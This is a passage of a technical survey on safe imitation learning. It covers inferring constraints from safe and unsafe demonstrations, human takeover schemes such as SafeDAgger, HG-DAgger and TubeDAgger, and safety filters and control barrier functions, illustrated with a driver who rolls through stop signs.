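| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 0.87 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 0.94 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 1.46 |
| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 0.95 |

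SafeMIL did very well on the speed limits but clearly lost to the T-REX variant on Circle. The negative numbers on Button mean that all the learners, including the plain clone, had a lower cost than the COptiDICE policy. A figure near zero therefore shows only that a policy is about as safe as COptiDICE, which the SafeDICE tests had already shown to be weak on Button. Burnwal and colleagues' headline figure, that SafeMIL is 3.7 times better than the best rival, is a median of ratios between these relative costs, so it has the same problem.

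SafeDICE did worse than cloning on three of the six tasks. This may be partly because it had at most a tenth as many unlabelled runs here as in its own tests.

### Keeping the reward high without measuring it

For its tests, *SafeMIL* took safe runs from the quarter of the data with the lowest constraint cost and unsafe runs from the quarter with the highest, and left out the rest. Real drivers don't divide so clearly into safe and unsafe. A second paper, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), kept every run that earned more than half of the available reward, whatever its constraint cost.

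Reweighting recorded runs also has a limit when no run is clean. If every trip has between 20 and 40 rolls, a learner that copies only the best trips will still roll about 20 times. OSIL instead trains a critic, Q̂(s, a), which estimates the total learned cost that will follow an action, and uses it to move the policy away from costly actions:

L(π) = −E_U [ log π(a | s) ] + w E [ Q̂(s_0, π(s_0)) ]

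The first term is ordinary cloning of the unlabelled runs. The second is the expected learned cost from the start of a run, s_0, multiplied by a weight w.

No reward appears in this loss. Burnwal and colleagues justify the omission with a lower bound on the learner's reward. Let π_U be the policy that produced the unlabelled runs, and let A be the most that a single action can change the learner's expected total reward, compared with its average choice in that state. Then

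J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_U) − (2A / (1 − γ)) √( max_s KL(π_U ‖ π) )

A learner that stays close to drivers who earn a high reward will therefore earn a high reward too, even if nobody recorded the reward. But the bound guarantees nothing for a learner that always obeys the constraint. The fleet's drivers together roll through 12% of signs, so a learner that never rolls assigns zero probability to something they do, which makes the divergence infinite. Cloning also reduces the average divergence over recorded states, whereas the bound depends on the largest divergence. The bound is therefore a reason to include the cloning term, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

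The weight w increases when the learner's first action has a higher estimated cost than the recorded one and decreases when it has a lower one. OSIL therefore compares the learner with the recorded drivers rather than with a budget, unlike the multiplier in the section on known constraints. A designer still has to set the overall scale of w by hand, and Burnwal and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to it.

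The experiments used the same six tasks, again with 50 labelled runs for each. On the Ant task, the labelled runs had an average cost of 460, compared with 122 for the unlabelled ones. Measured relative to a constrained method given the true rewards and costs, OSIL's average cost across the tasks was about 2.8 times lower than the best rival's. SafeDICE did no better than cloning on most tasks, which is to be expected when the unlabelled runs no longer fall into two kinds.

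Replacing the learned cost with the true one made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and helped on Circle. On Goal and Button, OSIL was safer with the learned cost but earned less reward. Its results on Circle worsened gradually as the number of labelled runs fell from 50 to 5. With 50 labelled runs, it still outperformed the other methods when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

The kind of bad run matters more than an occasional wrong label. When Burnwal and colleagues used labelled runs with a high cost but a low reward, neither OSIL nor any method they compared it with learned a safe policy. Recordings of bad drivers crashing may therefore do little to help a learner avoid the unsafe habits of skilled drivers. Burnwal and colleagues also warn that the learner may not avoid a bad behaviour that is missing from the labelled runs.

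When the learner can practise in a simulator, adversarial training can use bad examples directly. MixGAIL (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) trains a driving policy on good demonstrations and examples of collisions. As in GAIL, the learner gains reward for resembling the good demonstrations, and a separate constraint function reduces its reward for resembling the collisions.

### Inferring the rule from what a safe demonstrator avoids

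Sometimes a designer has only good examples, such as recordings of a careful driver who stops fully at all 100 stop signs. Suppose the task reward favours arriving early. Rolling through the signs would have saved time, but the driver never did it, so something other than the reward must have ruled it out. Inverse constraint learning generalises this reasoning by inferring that a behaviour is probably forbidden if it would have earned more reward and the demonstrator avoided it.

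Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set this up as a game between a policy and a constraint:

max_c max_{λ ≥ 0} min_π { J(π_D, R − λc) − J(π, R − λc) }

Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f over a run, c is a candidate constraint cost, and λ is the penalty for each unit of it. The procedure is:

1. Start with any candidate c.
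2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible, with a total cost under c no higher than the demonstrator's own.
3. Compare all the policies trained so far with the demonstrator, and switch to the candidate under which their costs exceed the demonstrator's by the most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the candidate that does best on validation data.

If the first candidate constraint forbids nothing, the first policy rolls through all 100 stop signs. Under a ban on rolling, this policy has 100 violations and the careful driver has none, so step 3 selects the ban, and the next policy stops at every sign.

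The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator. If ε̄ is the average regret of the constraint's side of the game, in the sense used for DAgger, then some candidate in the sequence leads to a policy with

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_D) + ε̄T and J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_D)

where C is the true constraint cost. With T = 100 and ε̄ = 0.01, the learner rolls at most once more per trip than the demonstrator, and arrives at least as early on average. The result assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, and it ignores errors from having few recordings. Unlike GAIL, the game penalises a learner only for being less safe than the demonstrator, never for being safer.

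Kim and colleagues tried the method on a simulated four-legged robot with either a speed limit or a boundary it mustn't cross. When they restricted the candidates to linear functions of the relevant variable, the learned constraint converged to the true one.

### Why one task is not enough

A commuter who takes the same route every day never enters most of the side streets, so a ban on side streets explains the recordings just as well as a ban on rolling does. The problem is worse if the learner explores at random, because it then visits every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates it from the demonstrator forbids every state the demonstrator hasn't visited. Such a constraint might be safe on the commute, but it would be useless for a delivery round.

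Kim and colleagues address this by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint. They sum the game's payoff over the tasks and require a single c for all of them. If the driver takes a side street in even one task, the ban on side streets no longer fits the demonstrations, but the ban on rolling still fits every trip.

An experiment tested this in a maze where the robot could pass through walls at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had its own route. A constraint learned from a single task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the routes. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum didn't work either. A single constraint trained on the pooled data from all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

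Identifying the constraint exactly would take far more than ten tasks. Kim and colleagues show that it requires as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must limit each of those policies. Even a small problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions would need 5,000 policies. They regard exact identification as too strong a goal, since the constraint matters only where the learner would go in pursuit of reward. If tasks come at random from a fixed source, a moderate number is enough to make the learner nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average over new tasks. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

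An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), also looks for a constraint shared across tasks but errs in the other direction. It can recover a guaranteed underapproximation, a forbidden set that lies entirely inside the true one. The learner then never treats a safe state as forbidden, but it may miss some unsafe ones.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that if inverse constraint learning works perfectly on a driver who avoids trees, the learned constraint marks the positions of the trees and also every state from which the car can no longer avoid one. Control engineers call this whole region the backward reachable tube of the failure states.

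Suppose a car must stop before crossing a stop line. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it is only 8 metres from the line, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but it certainly will. A driver who always obeys the rule is therefore never in that state, so we can't tell from recordings of safe driving whether the rule forbids crossing the line without stopping or being 8 metres away at 10 m/s.

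The proof follows the same reasoning. Avoiding the failure states and avoiding the whole tube are problems with exactly the same solutions. In the first round of the game, an unconstrained learner that acts with some randomness visits every state. The best classifier for separating the learner's states from the demonstrator's is

ĉ(s) = log [ ρ_π(s) / ρ_D(s) ]

This cost is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator also acts randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube, the states with infinite cost are exactly the tube. Real demonstrators don't cover the safe states this thoroughly, but pooling several tasks helps here too.

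Qadri and colleagues checked this on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, with demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs. They compared a car that could change its speed and direction quickly with one that had less than half as much control. The less agile car had the larger tube, and for both cars the learned constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver computed from the known obstacle. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations barely covered.

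This helps a designer who will use the constraint on the same machine. A constraint that marks states from which a crash is unavoidable gives the learner an earlier signal than one that marks only the crash, so training should need less data. Computing a tube normally requires knowing the failure states, but here safe demonstrations are used instead.

Moving the constraint to a different machine is riskier. Suppose the demonstrations come from a lorry that can brake at only 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A car that can brake twice as hard could safely be 15 metres from the line at that speed, but the lorry's constraint forbids it, so the car will drive more cautiously than necessary.

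In the other direction, the car's constraint permits the lorry to be 15 metres from the line at 10 m/s, when it is already too late to stop. A learner that plans ahead can still use this constraint, because it will avoid states that lead inevitably to forbidden ones, but one that checks only the present state would react too late. If one tube lies inside the other, as Qadri and colleagues assume, the car's constraint doesn't make the lorry needlessly cautious, because the lorry can't stop in time from any state where the car can't. They nevertheless say that moving a constraint from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one also causes needless caution.

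As future work, they suggest learning a constraint for each of several machines and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With enough variety among the machines, this set should shrink towards the true failure states.

### Returning to familiar states

Some methods estimate only the probability that each step belongs with the demonstrations, without learning the constraint itself. One way to judge a whole trajectory is to multiply these probabilities, but this is very strict. If each of 100 steps has a probability of 0.99, the product is only 0.37. A single step with a very low probability can bring the product close to zero even if the rest of the trajectory is fine, so the learner gains little by recovering after a mistake.

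Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, make the judgement at each step instead. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, assumes a known task reward and gives the learner

I(s) R(s, a) + (1 − I(s)) r_s(s)

where I(s) is the estimated probability that the state belongs with the demonstrated ones and r_s is a penalty. A car that drifts out of its lane into unfamiliar states collects penalties until it returns, and from then on it earns the task reward again. Steering back is therefore worthwhile at any point in the trip.

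SafeQIL also limits the estimated future reward of unfamiliar states. When the learner reaches one, training finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any estimate higher than that state's. Otherwise a large reward beyond the unfamiliar states could outweigh the penalties along the way. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar actions never have a higher estimated future reward than demonstrated ones if I(s) is always exactly 0 or 1. They say this is no longer guaranteed when I(s) is a probability in between, as it is with a trained discriminator.

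### What these methods learn from an unsafe demonstrator

Inverse constraint learning and SafeQIL both assume that the demonstrator obeys the rule, as the careful driver does. The driver who rolls at random through 30% of stop signs violates that assumption.

In Kim and colleagues' single-task method, the learner's limit under each candidate constraint is the demonstrator's own total. Even if training settles on a ban on rolling, the learner may still roll 30 times per trip, as the demonstrator did. The multi-task version sets the limit at zero and, before training starts, discards every candidate whose limit any demonstrator exceeds, including one that counts each roll as 1.

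A method that learns a set of forbidden states does worse because it forbids only what the demonstrator never does. A single demonstrated roll makes it treat rolling as allowed. The reward for arriving early then favours rolling at every sign, so the learner could go from the driver's 30 violations per trip to 100. SafeQIL has the same weakness, because crossing the line at 10 km/h now appears in the demonstrations and so earns the full task reward. SafeDICE and SafeMIL use the same recordings as evidence against rolling, but only because a supervisor labelled them.

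These methods tolerate demonstrators who earn low task reward, but not ones who break the constraint as often as the stop-sign driver. The guarantee of Kim and colleagues doesn't require the demonstrator to earn the highest possible reward. When they repeated their speed and boundary tests with random noise added to the demonstrator's actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learner earned more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* likewise allows for demonstrations that are suboptimal by a bounded amount. Neither result helps with the stop-sign driver, because a learner that was just as safe as this driver would still roll through stop signs 30 times per trip.

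The driver also stops at 70 signs and loses time by doing so, which is evidence that something discourages rolling. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this evidence, but it infers only a mild dislike of about 0.85 per roll, as calculated in the section on GAIL. A slightly larger reward for speed would outweigh that dislike.

Another approach is to treat rare behaviour as noise and forbid anything the demonstrator does less often than some threshold. A threshold high enough to forbid this driver's rolls through stop signs would also forbid many manoeuvres that the learner needs, such as emergency swerves, which are also rare. The approach might work for a driver who rolls through only one stop sign in a thousand.

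Adding more drivers doesn't help if the method requires every demonstrator to satisfy the constraint, since each new driver can only rule out candidate constraints. Removing the bad trips first does help. If some trips are clean, a supervisor can keep those and run inverse constraint learning on them alone. If every trip contains about 30 rolls, the designer has to replace the recordings with those of a different driver. Adding the new recordings to the old ones would leave the rolls in the data, where they would still count as proof that rolling is allowed.

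## Overriding unsafe actions during training and in use

The methods so far change what the learner learns. A designer can also let the policy propose any action and override the dangerous ones. Takeover variants of DAgger do this by handing control to the demonstrator. Safety filters instead check proposed actions against a model of the constraint and replace any that fail.

The choice between handing control to the demonstrator and using a safety filter matters most when the demonstrator breaks the rule. Suppose the learner is about to roll through a stop sign at a junction where the driver always does the same. If the driver takes over, the car will still roll through. A filter given the position of the stop line and the car's maximum braking will stop the car, whatever the driver would have done.

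### Predicting disagreement

DAgger runs a half-trained policy and needs a label for every state it visits. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to reduce both the danger and the labelling with a variant called SafeDAgger. It measures how far the learner's action is from the demonstrator's,

ε(s) = ‖π(s) − π_D(s)‖²

and counts a state as safe if ε(s) is no greater than a threshold τ. A second network, the safety policy, learns to predict from the camera image whether the gap will exceed τ, so the demonstrator doesn't have to supply an action at every step. Each round has three steps:

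1. The learner drives while the safety policy predicts a small gap, and the demonstrator drives when it predicts a large one.
2. The demonstrator's actions in the states with a large predicted gap go into the dataset. The other states are discarded.
3. The learner trains on the whole dataset, and the safety policy then trains on the new learner's errors.

In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the demonstrator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger. Its learner also drove more laps without crashing and did less damage to the car. Zhang and Cho think it learned faster because the selected states were the difficult ones. They suggest that the safety policy could stay on after training, with a human driver ready to take over.

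This method treats the learner as safe whenever it acts like the demonstrator. In the experiments, ε compared only steering angles, so a learner that steered straight towards a stop line without braking would have counted as safe even if the demonstrator always stopped there. Adding the brake to ε would fix that, but no measure of disagreement can detect a violation that the learner and the demonstrator both commit.

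Zhang and Cho also say that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's guarantee if τ rises gradually. Once τ exceeds every gap, the learner is always in control, as in DAgger with β = 0. But SafeDAgger would then select no states for labelling and gain no new training data. Getting DAgger's guarantee would require also labelling the states that SafeDAgger doesn't select.

### Doubt as a substitute for danger

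A single threshold τ is hard to set because the same error can be harmless in one place and serious in another. Steering five degrees off course matters much more beside a wall than in an empty car park. Ideally τ would be smaller near hazards, but that requires knowing where they are.

In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) used the learner's uncertainty to decide whether the learner or the demonstrator acts. A careful demonstrator stays away from danger, so a state unlike the demonstrated ones is more likely to be dangerous or close to danger. Their method computes the learner's action several times, each time with some of the network's units randomly switched off (dropout). The learner keeps control if at least a fraction p of these actions are within τ of the demonstrator's. They set p to 0.6, so at least six out of ten actions would have to be this close.

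A year later, the same researchers replaced dropout with several networks trained on the same data. In the version described by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, the learner acts only if

‖ā − a_D‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where ā is the average of the networks' actions, a_D is the demonstrator's action, σ² is the variance among the networks and χ is a second threshold. The condition on τ is SafeDAgger's rule, except that it uses the demonstrator's actual action and not a prediction. The condition on χ is called the doubt rule.

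Menda and colleagues tested each rule alone on balancing a pendulum, with thresholds set so that both let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The doubt rule let the learner act in states close to those the demonstrator had already labelled. The disagreement rule let it act in scattered states where it happened to agree with the demonstrator, and some of these states were dangerous.

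They then tried both rules on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with five networks and seven rounds of training. When the two rules lowered the joint score of demonstrator and learner by the same amount, the doubt rule produced a better learner. Using both rules together was more cautious than using either alone, and at one setting it also improved the learner slightly.

These results provide little evidence about constraints, because HalfCheetah has no defined failure and the experiment used the joint score as a proxy for safety. The dropout study likewise counted a method as safe if the pair earned as much reward as the demonstrator did alone. By that standard, a pair that rolled through 30 stop signs would count as safe if it earned the driver's usual reward. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their rule conflates safety with familiarity. It fails where the demonstrator often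 has to pass close to danger, as in a narrow gap, because those states are familiar but risky.

### Takeover at the stop sign

Suppose the driver always rolls through the same 30 stop signs at 10 km/h, and takes over when the learner's speed differs from their own by more than 5 km/h. A learner that rolls through those signs at a similar speed keeps control. If the signs appear often in the data, the networks also predict similar speeds, so the doubt rule doesn't trigger a takeover either.

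If the learner stops at one of the 30 signs the driver rolls through, however, its speed differs from the driver's by 10 km/h. The driver then takes over and rolls through the sign, which adds another unsafe example to the training data. If the learner stopped at all 100 signs, the driver would take over at the 30 where the learner was safer.

A driver who rolls through stop signs at random can make the result worse. Networks trained on squared error learn that driver's average speed at the line, 3 km/h. When the driver would have stopped, the gap is only 3 km/h, so the learner keeps control and creeps over the line. When the driver would have rolled, the gap is 7 km/h, so the driver takes over and rolls. The car therefore commits a violation at every sign, compared with 30 in 100 for the driver alone. Menda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one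 preferred action in each state.

If the driver always stops, the same rules work as intended. When the learner fails to brake on the approach, its braking soon differs from the driver's by more than the threshold, and the driver takes over with room to stop. Takeover based on disagreement can therefore prevent violations that the learner adds, but it preserves those copied from the demonstrator.

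### Letting a person decide when to intervene

To avoid shared steering, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) has a person watch the learner, take full control when the situation looks dangerous, and hand it back once it is safe. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adds only the actions from these interventions to the training data.

The interventions also determine a threshold for doubt. The learner is an ensemble, and the system records the learner's doubt each time the person takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records, which come from the best-trained versions of the learner.

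The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's learner improved faster and more steadily than DAgger's, which became erratic in later rounds as the person had less control of the car. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the person's labels got worse because the steering had begun to feel delayed.

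The learned doubt threshold separated safer starting points from riskier ones. From states below it, the final policy had 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre from states above it. Doubt was therefore a useful warning signal, but the collision rate was far from safe even below the threshold.

In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, each policy drove for roughly a kilometre. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. Zero events in one kilometre is compatible with a true rate of about three per kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers. They also say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

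HG-DAgger relies on the supervisor to judge what is safe, so it can correct copied violations if the supervisor is stricter than the original demonstrator. However, the old recordings still influence the policy. If they contain ten rolls at a quiet junction and a new supervisor stops there three times, the average speed at the line falls only from 10 to 7.7 km/h. The designer would have to remove the old rolls or give the new stops much more weight.

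Some methods also learn from the moments when nobody intervenes. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats an action as good enough if the supervisor lets it pass, and treats the state just before an intervention as bad. With this method, a learner learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of human control. But the method also counts inattention as approval, so if a supervisor is looking elsewhere during a rolling stop, or sees nothing wrong with it, the learner learns that rolling stops are acceptable.

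### Staying inside the demonstrator's reachable states

A recent alternative measures familiarity before training starts. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, run the demonstrator many times and compute, for each moment t, an ellipsoid that should contain the states the demonstrator can reach. The sequence of ellipsoids is called a reach-tube. The demonstrator takes over when

‖A_t(s_t − c_t)‖ > β₊ r_t

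where c_t is the centre of the tube, r_t is its radius, and the matrix A_t rescales the state to account for the ellipsoid's shape. Control returns to the learner when the distance falls below β₋ r_t. With β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.7, for example, the learner loses control at 90% of the radius and regains it at 70%. The gap between the two thresholds stops control from flickering back and forth. The learner may act quite differently from the demonstrator as long as it stays in the tube.

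The comparison below includes LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that also uses two thresholds. It counts changes of control before the learner could do the task alone:

| Task | Changes: LazyDAgger | Changes: EnsembleDAgger | Changes: TubeDAgger | Reward: LazyDAgger | Reward: EnsembleDAgger | Reward: TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 242 | 220 | 187 | 8,013 | 8,066 | 7,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 536 | 109 | 84 | 10,197 | 10,790 | 9,135 |
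| Double pendulum | 2,327 | 0 | 0 | 8,651 | 8,666 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum | 1,426 | 284 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

TubeDAgger needed the fewest changes, or tied for the fewest, on every task. The counts in the appendix are quite different, but TubeDAgger's are still the lowest. On HalfCheetah, TubeDAgger's reward was 10% to 15% lower than the other methods', although Lemmel and colleagues describe the rewards as maintained.

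If the tube is too narrow, the demonstrator does nearly all the driving and the method becomes cloning. If it is too wide, the demonstrator rarely intervenes and the learner stops improving too early. The method also has to match the current state to the right moment of the run. A car that waits ten seconds for a pedestrian falls ten seconds behind the tube and may appear to be far outside it.

Lemmel and colleagues offer a guarantee for the finished policy. They compute a second tube for the learner, and if it lies inside the demonstrator's tube at every moment, the learner is as safe as the demonstrator with a chosen probability. If the demonstrator is the stop-sign driver, the guarantee allows the learner to roll at 10 km/h. They also mention an optional check for overlap between the demonstrator's tube and known unsafe states, and collecting more demonstrations if there is any. The check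 would correctly reject this driver's tube, but more trips by the same driver would never make it pass.

All these rules need thresholds. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a target result instead, such as asking for help before 90% of the actions that would fail. When the robot is uncertain, it shows its planned action to a teacher, who approves or corrects it, and the system uses this feedback to adjust the threshold towards the target. It also occasionally asks at random, which improves the adjustment. The method suits decisions that leave time for a reply, such as where to grasp an object, better than it suits steering. It assumes high-quality demonstrations and counts any action the teacher rejects as a failure.

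### Checking that a way out remains

A safety filter doesn't need the demonstrator's input, but it does need to predict whether a safe fallback will still exist after an action. The car from the previous section needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the policy proposes holding that speed for the next 0.1 seconds when the car is 12 metres from the stop line, the filter allows it, because the car will still have 11 metres left. At 10.5 metres, the same action would leave only 9.5 metres, so the filter makes the car brake immediately.

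*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* builds this check into GAIL. Let d(s) be minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge, so that it is negative when the car is clear of both. The danger of an action is

w(s, a) = min_π max_σ max_t d(s_t)

where π ranges over the car's possible fallback manoeuvres, σ over everything the other drivers might do, and t over later times. The action is safe if w is zero or less, which means that some fallback avoids a collision even if the others behave as badly as they can. The method then proceeds as follows:

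1. The policy proposes an action, here a combination of forward and sideways acceleration.
2. The filter divides the possible actions into a grid of boxes and tests each box against emergency braking and simple swerves.
3. If the proposal lies in a safe box, the car carries it out unchanged. If not, the filter moves it into the nearest safe box.
4. If no box is safe, the car follows the fallback that it stored at the previous step.

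Testing one action can be enough to show that every action in a box is safe. If the car would keep at least 3 metres of clearance after the action at the centre of the box, then w = −3. If w changes by at most 2 per unit change in the action, every action within 1.5 units of the centre is also safe.

Training the policy through the filter with GAIL requires the probability density of the final action, which simple projection can make infinite. Suppose the policy proposes braking uniformly between 0 and 5 m/s², a density of 0.2, and only 2.5 or more is safe. Projection moves the unsafe half of the proposals to exactly 2.5, where the density becomes infinite. The fail-safe method instead adds 2.5 to each unsafe proposal, so the density over the safe range is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. In general, the density at a point is the sum of the contributions from all the boxes that map there, adjusted for any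 stretching. Training can then use this density like that of any other policy.

The method was tested on drone recordings of a German highway, with about 1,500 vehicle paths of roughly 20 seconds each. Ordinary GAIL crashed or left the road in 13% of runs with one type of policy network and 11% with another. Reward-augmented imitation learning, which penalises collisions, did so in 22% and 11%. The fail-safe version had no crashes with either network, but it strayed 26% to 32% further from the human drivers' paths than GAIL did.

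The guarantee behind those zeros depends on several conditions. The filter must know the positions of the other vehicles, how its own car responds to commands, and how hard the others can accelerate and brake. The car must also start in a state with at least one safe action. The experiment removed unsafe starting states, and removed other vehicles once they were behind the car. The justification for ignoring those vehicles is that a car isn't to blame when someone drives into it from behind, but this addresses legal fault better than physical safety. Without that exception, though, a filter that assumed the worst of the driver behind might find no safe action.

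The grid also limits the method to machines with few controls. With ten divisions per dimension, a machine controlled by two kinds of acceleration has 100 boxes to test, while a robot arm with seven joints has ten million.

### Filtering the plans of a robot arm

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024), short for reachability-aided imitation learning, filters whole plans for robot arms. It leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds the filter only when the policy is in use. The policy plans 32 steps ahead, and the robot carries out the first 8 or 16. Meanwhile, the filter computes a volume certain to contain every part of the arm during the next stretch, because checking only the position at each step could miss a collision in between. If that volume touches no obstacle and the arm could still stop safely at the end of the stretch, the robot continues with the plan. Otherwise, it follows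 the backup plan from the previous check.

Jung and colleagues tested the filter on a robot finding its way through a maze and on an arm that had to pick a can out of clutter. The policies were Diffusion Policy, which generates a plan by gradually refining random noise, and ACT, which predicts a block of actions at once. A run counts as safe below only if it succeeded with no violation at any point:

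| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, filter | Steps, no filter | Steps, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, Diffusion Policy | 100% | 15% | 97% | 278 | 310 |
| Large maze, Diffusion Policy | 100% | 15% | 95% | 470 | 532 |
| Can, Diffusion Policy | 78% | 58% | 68% | 723 | 1,385 |
| Can, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% | 1,435 | 1,294 |

No collisions occurred with the filter on. In the mazes, the training data included runs that hit the walls, so this result is direct evidence that a filter can stop copied violations. The filter lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points and made runs about 12% longer. A softer approach, in which a classifier steered plans away from likely collisions, raised the rate of safe success only from 15% to 18%.

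The demonstrations with the can were all safe, so the violations came from the policies, mostly from pushing the clutter aside. The filter had greater drawbacks here. Diffusion Policy took nearly twice as long because it kept producing plans that the filter rejected, and ACT completed fewer safe runs with the filter than without it. Across policies trained with different settings, the change in safe success ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 16. The policies with the highest raw success tended to lose the most, since some of that success depended on collisions. It is therefore better to test policies with the filter on when choosing between them.

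The filter also has to be fast. On a real arm moving a bottle among wine glasses, each check took about 0.42 seconds. A car at 10 m/s would travel 4.2 metres in that time. The guarantee assumes that the obstacles stay still and that the system knows their positions and can predict the arm's state when the next plan begins. It also assumes a maximum acceleration for each joint, which Jung and colleagues took from the demonstrations, plus a small margin. If the arm accelerated harder than that, it could leave the volume the filter had checked.

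### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function summarises safety in a single number h(s), which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. An action that leads from s to s' after a time Δt is allowed if

[h(s') − h(s)] / Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast the safety margin can shrink, and the limit gets tighter as the margin gets smaller.

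For the car approaching the stop line, h can be the distance to the line minus the distance needed to stop. With α(h) = h and Δt = 0.1 seconds, the condition becomes h(s') ≥ 0.9 h(s), so the margin can lose at most a tenth of its value per step and never becomes negative. At 10 m/s and 30 metres from the line, h is 20, and holding speed reduces it to 19, which is allowed. At 14 metres, h is 4, and holding speed would reduce it to 3, below the limit of 3.6, so the car has to brake at about 3 m/s². The fallback check would have let it hold its speed for several more metres. A barrier function therefore tends to intervene earlier and more gently.

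Someone has to supply h, which takes one formula for a stop line but is harder for contact with people, since how close a robot may come to a person's arm depends partly on the person. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a method called SECURE to learn h from examples. SECURE trains h to be positive in states from safe demonstrations and negative in "near-dangerous" states, which a person also supplies, for instance by moving an arm close to a stationary robot. Nobody has to demonstrate an injury, because the robot would have to pass through a near-dangerous state to cause one.

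In use, SECURE samples a batch of actions from the policy and keeps those that satisfy the condition. If enough pass, it averages them, since the average is more likely to serve the task than a random safe action. If the average fails the condition, it takes the nearest safe action. If too few actions pass, it samples more widely in the directions that seem dangerous.

The tests compared SECURE with cloning and with AIRL, an adversarial method related to GAIL:

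| Task | Success: cloning | Success: AIRL | Success: SECURE | Dangerous: cloning | Dangerous: AIRL | Dangerous: SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive among 16 moving cars | 17.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% | 65.7% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Push a tall block | 22.7% | 52.9% | 96.6% | 72.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Cut food beside a person | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The filter did not lower the success rate here, and on the block task it raised it greatly, because a block that topples never reaches its target. The cutting task used a real robot, with only ten runs per method. Even if none of ten runs is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous runs could be as high as one in four.

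The researchers separately compared learned barriers with one known to be correct. The learned barriers classed 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, and the condition gives no protection in those states. Yang and colleagues therefore describe SECURE's assurance as empirical and not absolute. The method also needs a model of how actions change the state. They report good results even with up to half the labels wrong. This is hard to interpret because labels flipped at random half the time carry no information.

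SECURE assumes that every state in the demonstrations is safe, so, like SafeQIL, it would treat the driver's rolls through stop signs as allowed. Adding those rolls to the near-dangerous examples would only give the network contradictory labels. The examples that define h must come from another source, such as a careful driver or a written rule, even if the policy learns the rest of the task from the driver who rolls.

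### Filtering during training or only in use

Adding a filter after training takes less work than training with one, and the filter then works with any policy, but the policy wasn't trained with it. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* gives an example in which a learner occasionally drifts towards the car in front. Without a filter, it gets too close, then drops back, as it learned to do in training. A filter added later steers it onto the hard shoulder instead, where it stays for the rest of the run because it never encountered the shoulder in training.

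If the drift has a 0.001 chance of occurring at each step, the unfiltered learner spends an average of about 0.2 of its 100 steps away from its normal position, while the filtered learner spends about 5 on the hard shoulder. Error grows linearly with the length of the run for the unfiltered learner but roughly quadratically for the filtered one, so doubling the length doubles the first figure and roughly quadruples the second. A learner trained through the filter would have learned either to avoid the shoulder or to leave it.

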